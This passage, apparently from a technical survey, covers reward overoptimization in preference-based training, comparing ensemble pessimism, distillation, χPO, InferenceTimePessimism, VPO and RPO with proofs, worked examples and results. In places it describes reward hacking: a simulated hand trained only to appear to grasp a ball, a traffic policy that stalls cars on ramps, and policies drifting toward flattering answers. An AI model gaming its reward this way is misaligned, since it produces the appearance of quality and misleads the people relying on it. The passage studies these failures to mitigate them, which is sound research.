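| Lowest of five, on average | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The worst-case rule almost quadruples A's lead, so it gives up more whenever B is actually the better response.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$ and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent without label noise and about 75 percent with it. Neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but using the average score did when labels were noisy.

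These gains are measured against single reward models at the end of optimization, after some runs had passed their peak in true quality. The gains would be smaller for developers who stopped at the peak, although finding it requires a reliable measure of true quality.

With PPO, the two rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the average score increased the variance between members by a factor of about 2.5, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20 percent, because the penalty kept the policy on responses that the members scored similarly.

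Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of values for $\gamma$ worked. Their best value for best-of-$n$ was 0.5, and they used 0.1 in the PPO experiment on variance. The penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived corresponds to $\gamma = 1/(2\beta)$, which would be 50 at a KL weight of 0.01, so using the theoretical value unchecked is risky. They also note that the worst-case rule can do worse than the average when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar, because it uses only the lowest score.

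Every member of an ensemble must also score every response during training. To avoid this extra computation, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model. Coste and colleagues found that five members did little better than four. They tested small models with a fixed set of comparisons, and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting labels.

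### Pessimism in the training target

DPO has no explicit reward to subtract a penalty from. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, therefore reintroduce a reward model but still avoid reinforcement learning. They trace DPO's failures to pairs with only one label. For such a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The KL weight $\beta$ can slow this growth but can't stop it. If no preferred response also appears as a rejected one, a flexible policy can minimize the loss while giving almost no probability to any response in the dataset, including the preferred ones.

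Their remedy is distillation, in which the policy learns to reproduce the scores of a trained reward model $\hat r$. The loss is the squared difference between two reward gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

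If the reward model scores $y_1$ 1.5 points higher than the other response and $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the difference between the two log ratios is 15. DPO sets no upper limit on this difference. The pairs don't need preference labels, and developers can compute all the scores before training starts. Another remedy keeps DPO's loss and adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses.

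With a sufficiently diverse set of pairs, distillation has the same solution as reinforcement learning against $\hat r$, so it inherits the errors in $\hat r$. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a pessimistic version, in which they take a family of reward models that all fit the comparisons reasonably well and seek the policy with the largest worst-case improvement across the family. They prove that this is equivalent to adding a further KL term to the distillation loss.

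On unbiased preference data, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. On biased data it did significantly better, particularly in its pessimistic version. The worst-case argument depends on the family of reward models containing at least one reasonable approximation to people's preferences.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model. It then alternates between selecting responses by rejection sampling (best-of-$n$) and taking a gradient step that makes the reward model more pessimistic. An algorithm such as PPO then trains a policy with the resulting reward model. In principle, this last step needs no KL penalty or other regularization, because the reward model is already pessimistic.

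That claim is strongest for policies similar to those used in fine-tuning. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the original policy. With $n = 64$, a response that had a one-in-a-million probability stays below one in 15,000, so it would rarely appear during fine-tuning. PPO without a KL penalty could make the same response the policy's usual answer, and the response's score would then depend on how the reward model generalizes. Fine-tuning can also prevent improvement by lowering the score of a good response that was rarely compared, which makes the final policy unlikely to produce it.

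### When every plausible reward model shares the error

All of these penalties depend on disagreement between ensemble members or between the rewards that fit the data. If every plausible reward model overrates a response by the same amount, the lowest score is too high by that amount and the variance does not change. The penalties therefore do not correct the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles.

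When labelers are biased, pessimism can even make the result worse. In the earlier flattery example, A's true value was 0.1. Suppose B's true value is 0.8, $\beta = 0.5$, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. Training on the average scores of 1.0 and 0.8 gives A a probability of 60 percent. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score lowers them to 0.9 and 0.2, which raises A's probability to 80 percent. B, the honest answer, gets the larger penalty because labelers have compared answers like it less often.

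The experiments with gold models could not have detected this failure because they use the gold model's score as the measure of true quality, so labeler bias cannot arise. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

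## Chi-squared regularization of the policy

The penalties described so far need an estimate of each reward's uncertainty, usually from an ensemble. Chi-squared Preference Optimization (χPO), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, does not. It changes one function in the DPO loss to penalize the policy far more for favoring responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Offline comparisons usually provide the least information about these responses.

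### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The KL divergence can stay small while the coverage coefficient becomes very large. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10 percent, the KL divergence is only 1.06, but the coverage coefficient is about 10,000.

Suppose the reward model overrates this response by 1 and scores all others correctly. Its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.001, so a test on such responses would almost certainly miss the problem. Its average error on the trained policy's responses is 100 times as large, at 0.1.

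The coverage coefficient limits how bad this can get. Write $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability ratio, $\Delta$ for the reward model's error on a response and $\varepsilon$ for its root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\Delta|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|\Delta|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}}.$$

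The middle step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the last step holds because averaging $u^2$ over the reference policy's responses equals averaging $u$ over the new policy's responses. In the example, $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so the bound is tight. Huang and colleagues prove a version for preference data, where $\Delta$ is the error in the reward difference between two responses.

The chi-squared divergence is the coverage coefficient in another form:

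$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(u-1)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{C}^{\pi} - 1\big).$$

Penalizing the chi-squared divergence therefore helps limit how much the policy can magnify errors in the reward. Keeping the KL divergence small does not guarantee that this magnification is limited.

### From the mixed penalty to the χPO loss

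DPO works because the KL penalty ties each response's reward to its probability ratio. Other penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(u)]$, where $f$ is convex, can do the same. If the best policy gives every response some probability, shifting a little of it from one response to another can't improve the objective. The reward minus the marginal cost of probability must then be equal for all responses to a prompt:

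$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + \lambda(x).$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, as in DPO. The KL penalty has $f(u) = u\log u$ and $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, which gives DPO. The chi-squared penalty has $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$ and $f'(u) = u - 1$.

Used alone, the chi-squared penalty breaks this relation. Its marginal cost stays finite as $u$ approaches zero, so the best policy may drop a response with a low reward altogether. Two dropped responses would then have the same implied reward, even if one were much worse than the other. With the KL penalty, the marginal cost falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so the best policy never drops a response that the reference policy can give. Huang and colleagues therefore keep both penalties. Adding their marginal costs gives the link function

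$$\phi(u) = (u - 1) + (\log u + 1) = u + \log u,$$

and the loss of χPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The full algorithm also clips the difference inside the logistic function at twice the reward range. The KL part can be very small, because replacing $\log u$ with $\gamma \log u$ for any $\gamma \in (0, 1]$ changes the guarantee only by a constant factor.

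The new term matters most when the ratio is large. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the labels imply that the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. To represent this difference, DPO would have to multiply the preferred response's probability by about 22,000, while χPO would have to multiply it by only 8.8.

The ratio also has an upper limit. Because $u$ averages 1 over the reference policy's responses, at least one response has $u \le 1$ and so $\phi(u) \le 1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no other response's $\phi(u)$ can be more than $R/\beta$ higher. For any response with $u > 1$, it follows that

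$$u \;<\; u + \log u \;\le\; 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

Under the KL penalty, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, the mixed penalty limits the ratio to 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 101 at $\beta = 0.01$.

For text, a limit of 11 is strict, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Over 200 tokens, the limit allows an average increase of only 1.2 percent per token. It also keeps the KL divergence below $\log 11$, or about 2.4, which best-of-$n$ sampling reaches with about 29 samples. The limit applies equally to good and bad responses, so an excellent answer with a reference probability of one in a million, the kind XPO was designed to find, can reach a probability of at most 11 in a million.

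Developers who prefer a separate reward model can apply the chi-squared penalty with PPO, a variant that Huang and colleagues call χ²-RLHF. It subtracts $\beta\,\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi)$ from each response's score, where the small constant $\eta$ caps the fraction at $1/\eta$. This version needs no link function and therefore no KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses χPO's link function to combine a reward learned from comparisons with one based on ratings.

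### The guarantee

Let $J$ be the true average reward, without any penalty, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO returns. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors, every policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}} + \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon = V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

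Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the size of the policy class, $R_{\max}$ is the reward range and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences that any policy in the class can imply.

The first term is the error in the reward estimate for $\pi^*$. The second is bias, the loss from penalizing a good policy for differing from the reference. The third is overoptimization error, the amount by which χPO may overestimate the reward of its policy. This third term stays small because the possible overestimate grows with the square root of $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$, while the penalty grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ itself, so past a certain distance from the reference policy the penalty is always larger.

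Ignoring constants, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a good policy has a coverage coefficient of 25, all three terms equal 0.05 at $\beta = 0.002$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.02 increases the bias to 0.5, and lowering it to 0.0002 increases the overoptimization error to 0.5.

DPO lacks the cancellation. Its bound also contains the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}}$, but nothing keeps $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ small, so in general it can only be bounded by the largest coefficient in the policy class. This dependence is called all-policy concentrability. With a well-chosen $\beta$, χPO achieves single-policy concentrability. Since the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, χPO can't end up much worse than its starting point when there are enough comparisons.

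The limit $V_{\max}$ caps every policy's probability ratio at about $V_{\max}/\beta$. This does not assume the problem away, because the best policy under the mixed penalty already stays below such a cap. Developers could therefore exclude all policies above it without losing the best one. Under the KL penalty, the same exclusion could remove the best policy, whose ratio may be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$.

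The KL penalty does better when the goal is to maximize the regularized reward, which is the reward minus the penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that, for this goal, the KL penalty combined with an explicitly pessimistic reward estimate needs data that covers only one policy, and that the number of samples required grows in inverse proportion to the allowed shortfall. Penalties with a strongly convex $f$, including the chi-squared penalty, achieve this rate without pessimistic estimates or single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues set a harder goal, because they measure the reward without subtracting the penalty and must shrink $\beta$ to keep the bias small.

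### Four responses and a wrong guess

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two others are rare, with probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the algorithm has no information about which is which. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0.

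With $n = 100$ comparisons, the chance that neither rare response appears in the data is about 13 percent. If neither appears, the two possible reward functions fit the labels equally well, and the algorithm may choose the wrong one. The table shows the result of the wrong choice at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
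| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Both algorithms use the same wrong reward. DPO multiplies the probability of the rare bad response by 119, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. χPO multiplies that probability by 5.7, and its average true reward is 0.47. DPO falls 0.30 short of the reward from always giving the safe response, while χPO falls 0.03 short.

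Neither algorithm could be expected to find the good rare response. A policy that always gives that response has a coverage coefficient of 200, while one that always gives the safe response has a coefficient of 2. χPO is guaranteed only to compete with policies that have low coefficients, like the second.

DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data. Researchers have often seen DPO make preferred and rejected responses less likely together, and this example offers one explanation. DPO extrapolates a high reward to a response outside the data, and the probability that response gains is taken from the responses in the data. χPO instead raises the probability of the safe response.

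A better choice of $\beta$ would have helped DPO here. At $\beta = 0.22$ its shortfall falls to 0.08, while χPO does best at about $\beta = 0.07$, with a shortfall of 0.02. To rule out tuning $\beta$ as a remedy, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. Gaining that small advantage requires a small $\beta$, which does harm on the first prompt. With both prompts, DPO's worst-case shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, whatever the value of $\beta$, whereas χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the number of comparisons $n$ starts at 100, it must rise to 10,000 to halve $1/\log n$, but only to 400 to halve $1/\sqrt{n}$. DPO with an added fine-tuning loss also fails on this construction.

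### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarization task used in other studies of overoptimization. They trained a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

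| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the usual setup for DPO, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, the two methods performed about equally. χPO did better than DPO when training was too long or the penalty too weak. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's summaries almost never won after four passes, while χPO's still won about half the time. χPO also overoptimized, and at $\beta = 0.05$ its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one and four passes.

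Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ favors χPO in this test, because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's. A larger $\beta$ might have protected DPO as well, but the experiment included only two values. Each method's best result came from the first row, so the evidence supports the claim that χPO tolerates poor settings better than DPO, but shows no clear gain for developers who choose good ones.

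The implementation also differed from the theory. Large probability ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the more general link function $u^{\alpha} + \gamma \log u$ and clipped extreme ratios. They searched over $\alpha$ values of 1/4 and 1 and $\gamma$ values of 0.1 and 1, while DPO had no equivalent search. Their parameter list gives 1.25 or 2.00 for $\alpha$, which fits the search only if the listed number is $1 + \alpha$. On that reading, five of the six χPO results used $u^{1/4}$ instead of $u$, and only the run with two passes at $\beta = 0.05$ used $u + \log u$. The $u^{1/4}$ term gives a weaker penalty, between KL and chi-squared, for which the guarantee improves more slowly with the number of comparisons.

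### Corrupted and private labels

χPO's loss is still a log loss, so one wrong label can have a large effect. If the policy implies a 99.9 percent chance that the first response wins and the label goes to the second, the log loss is 6.9, and it would keep growing with greater confidence. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, replace it with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can never exceed 1. They keep the link function and therefore the single-policy guarantee.

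They consider labels of which a fraction $\alpha$ may come from an arbitrary source, such as careless or malicious labelers. They also consider labelers who protect their privacy by randomized response, in which each label is flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{\rho})$ before anyone else sees it. At $\rho = 1$, 27 percent of labels are wrong. If labels take the values $z = \pm 1$, the flipping shrinks their average by a known factor, and the loss undoes this with a multiplier:

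$$\big(2p - 1 - c\,z\big)^2, \qquad c = \frac{e^{\rho}+1}{e^{\rho}-1},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the label is $+1$. At $\rho = 1$ the multiplier is about 2.2, and at $\rho = 0.1$, where the labels are almost random, it is about 20.

Zhou and colleagues find that corruption does more damage after the flipping than before it. If 5 percent of labels are corrupted before the flipping, the flipping shrinks them along with the honest labels, and the corrected average is off by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. If they are corrupted after the flipping, they are not shrunk, but the multiplier still enlarges them. The average can then be off by 0.16 at $\rho = 1$ and by about 1 at $\rho = 0.1$.

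One can run their algorithm without knowing which order applies. Under random flipping, its shortfall shrinks at the best possible rate, $1/\sqrt{n}$, even for general policy classes. An earlier DPO-style method for corrupted labels left a gap for such classes that no amount of data could close. The results are theoretical and don't cover a bias that all labelers share.

### The same penalty at inference and on behavior

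Developers can also apply the chi-squared penalty without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the weakness of best-of-$n$ sampling. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, the shortfall of best-of-$n$ is at most about

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

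More samples are more likely to include a good response, which reduces the first term. They also include more responses that the reward model badly overrates, which increases the second. Even with the best $n$, the shortfall can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a small coverage coefficient, the two rates differ by a factor of about ten.

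Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has three steps:

1. Sample $n$ responses, score them and find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0,\, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
2. Sample new responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response.

The result is approximately a sample from the best policy under the chi-squared penalty alone. That policy may give some responses zero probability, which is harmless here because the method does not need to recover rewards from probabilities.

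In the four-response example with the wrong fitted reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.31. The method would return the safe response 96.5 percent of the time and the bad rare response 3.5 percent, and would never return the other two. It would need about seven samples for each response it accepts. Best-of-100 would return the bad rare response 39 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return it more than 99 percent of the time.

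InferenceTimePessimism has the same three-part bound as χPO, and with the right $\beta$ it matches the lower limit up to a constant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-$n$ became more accurate and then less accurate as $n$ grew, while InferenceTimePessimism kept improving or leveled off. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that its performance could still fall with more samples if it started above the level the theorem guarantees, but not below that level.

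Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to behavior over time in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They measure how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, then compute the chi-squared divergence of these frequencies from those of a base policy. In one example, a traffic-control policy earns a high proxy reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do.

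Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation $r$ with the true reward under the base policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average frequency ratio minus 1, twice the divergence defined above. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. If the policy obtains the same proxy gain at $\chi^2 = 9$, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

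*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this result, gives the strength of the penalty as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The penalty vanishes for a perfect proxy and grows as the correlation $r$ weakens. Setting it requires estimating $r$, which takes some measurements of the true reward.

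### Unknown settings, labeler bias and circular preferences

The best $\beta$ for χPO is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}$, but developers don't know $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$, the coverage coefficient of the policy they hope to match. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose the best value from data. Making $\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ avoids the problem, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of the coverage coefficient. InferenceTimePessimism has the same difficulty, since its $\beta$ also depends on the reward model's error.

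The theorem is a guide to how errors scale, but its constants are too large for it to predict the size of the errors. In the four-response example with one prompt, no policy can fall short of the safe response by more than 0.5. With the published constants and a 5 percent chance of failure, the first term of the bound drops below 0.5 only after about 13 million comparisons. This number is so large partly because of the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which also appears in XPO's bound.

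The coverage coefficient also treats each response as unrelated to the others. If the reference policy often gives one wording of an answer and almost never another, a policy that favors the second wording receives a large penalty, even though a reward model may score both equally. Guarantees for some other methods use measures of coverage that account for such similarities. Huang and colleagues say their proof technique does not seem able to provide a guarantee of this kind.

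Labeler bias affects the chi-squared penalty differently from an ensemble-based one. The inequality $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|\Delta|] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}}$ holds for any error in the reward, including labeler bias, so the penalty limits how far training can magnify a bias toward rare responses, but it can't correct a bias toward common ones. In the earlier flattery example, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.5$, χPO would give the flattering response a probability of 55 percent, compared with 60 percent under the KL penalty and 80 percent after subtracting an ensemble's standard deviation.

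This protection weakens as labels accumulate. The recommended $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the assumption that the reward error does too, but the part of the error that comes from bias stays the same. With 100 times as many comparisons, $\beta$ would be a tenth as large and the policy could depart about ten times as far from the reference. The strength of the penalty in *Correlated Proxies* depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, not on the number of comparisons.

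χPO's guarantee also requires that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Without that assumption, preferences may be circular and there may be no best response. A common substitute is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that covering this policy is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which the reference policy covers a minimax winner well, with no probability ratio above 2. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the problems some opponent beats the algorithm's policy in at least 53 percent of comparisons on average. An algorithm must know how a policy fares against every possible opponent to be sure that none can beat it, and the data may not cover the opponent that matters.

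Their remedy is an iterative form of χPO based on self-play. It first fits a model that predicts which of two responses a labeler would prefer. In each round, it rewards a response according to its predicted result against a response from the current policy, and updates the policy under the mixed penalty. At the end, it returns a random mixture of all the policies. This works if, for any policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as its strongest opponent. This requirement is weaker than covering every policy but stronger than covering only the winner.

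## One likelihood term that serves optimism and pessimism

XPO and SELM explore by pushing down the log probability of responses from the reference policy. Pushing the same log probability up makes training cautious instead. The two losses differ only in a sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{optimistic}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

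$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pessimistic}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term added to the pessimistic loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on samples from the reference policy, so Huang and colleagues call the method DPO+SFT.

### VPO: one reward-fitting problem with a sign

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive both losses from a single problem. Their method, VPO, fits the reward by solving

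$$\min_r \; \mathcal{L}_R(r) - s\,\alpha\, J^*(r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reward model's loss and $J^*(r)$ is the highest regularized reward that any policy can achieve under $r$. Online, $s = +1$, which favors a reward with a high achievable value among those that fit the labels about equally well. Offline, $s = -1$, which favors a low one.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt would change $J^*$ without changing the fit. Mei and colleagues therefore require rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed "calibration policy" $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The rest takes three steps:

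1. Under the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$, every response's reward minus its KL penalty equals the value of the prompt. This is the identity behind XPO.
2. Because the identity holds for every response, one can average it over the calibration policy's responses.
3. The rewards average to zero there, which leaves $J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$.

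When the reference policy is the calibration policy, the problem becomes the two losses above. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy gave a common response 90 percent probability and a rare one 10 percent. If the rare response is better by 1, $J^*$ is 0.15, and if it is better by 2, $J^*$ is 0.73. When the labels fit both possibilities equally well, the plus sign selects the larger gap and gives the rare response 86 percent probability, while the minus sign selects the smaller gap and gives it 45 percent.

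The guarantees apply only to rewards that are linear in known features. Online, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ times a factor of $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ bounds the size of the reward's parameters. At $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. Offline, the shortfall falls like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons if the data cover the features well. As is usual for pessimistic guarantees, the offline bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, but it also depends on how well they cover the policy that VPO returns. If labelers never compared responses that differ in some feature, the general limit on this second coverage term grows with $N$, and the bound becomes uninformative.

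Mei and colleagues tested the two signs in separate experiments. For the pessimistic version, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired the correct answer to each training question with each wrong one. DPO's accuracy dropped after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. The preferences came from an answer key, so they lacked the noise of ordinary preference labels.

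The test of the optimistic version trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, using labels from a larger one. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with a stronger bonus, but ended higher. In direct comparisons with online DPO, the stronger bonus also did better.

Another experiment trained Zephyr-7B the same way as the SELM experiment and reused that experiment's DPO scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

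| Round | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: VPO | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that VPO beats DPO from their best win rates, which are 22.53 for VPO and 22.19 for DPO. But VPO reached that score in round 1, before the bonus could affect which responses received labels, and DPO is slightly ahead in the later rounds. VPO's small lead on MT-Bench in rounds 2 and 3 fits the theory better, though the scores have no error margins.

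### The fine-tuning loss as a guard against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrive at the pessimistic loss by imagining an adversary. Developers choose a policy, and the adversary then chooses the reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_R(r) \Big\}.$$

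The adversary looks for a reward that makes the policy score poorly relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, but $\mathcal{L}_R$ rises if that reward contradicts the labels. The adversary therefore has little freedom in setting rewards for responses that labelers compared often, and much more for responses that nobody compared.

This max-min problem is hard to solve for a language model, so Liu, Lu and colleagues swap the order and have the adversary choose the reward first. The best policy for that reward has the exact form that DPO uses, and the problem reduces to the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the baseline's responses. They call this method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the update from each pair, whereas the added term also changes the update's direction.

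They illustrate the benefit with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent, and the only label ranks $a$ above $b$. As in the earlier case with two compared responses, the DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to $c$, which was not compared. The table shows the probability of $c$ under each version of the loss.

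| Loss | Probability of $c$ |
|---|---|
| DPO | Undetermined |
| Pessimistic, with the preferred response as baseline | 0% |
| Pessimistic, with reference samples | 10% |
| Optimistic, with reference samples | As close to 100% as the policy class allows |

With reference samples, the pessimistic loss leaves $c$ at exactly its reference probability, because no label affects it. The optimistic loss moves almost all the probability to $c$, so labelers see it in the next round and can reject it.

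The pessimistic term protects less when a network generalizes from its labels in a way that favors a response that was never compared. The term measures how much probability the reference policy's usual responses lose, and hardly depends on which responses gain it. When training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10 percent, as in the example for the chi-squared penalty, the average of $-\log \pi$ increases by only about 0.1.

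The theorem for the max-min problem bounds the shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover, and the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem measures coverage by how much larger a candidate reward's error can be on that policy's responses than on the dataset, so unlike χPO's coverage coefficient, this measure accounts for similarities between responses. But the bound grows with the square of this measure and with $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the reward range.

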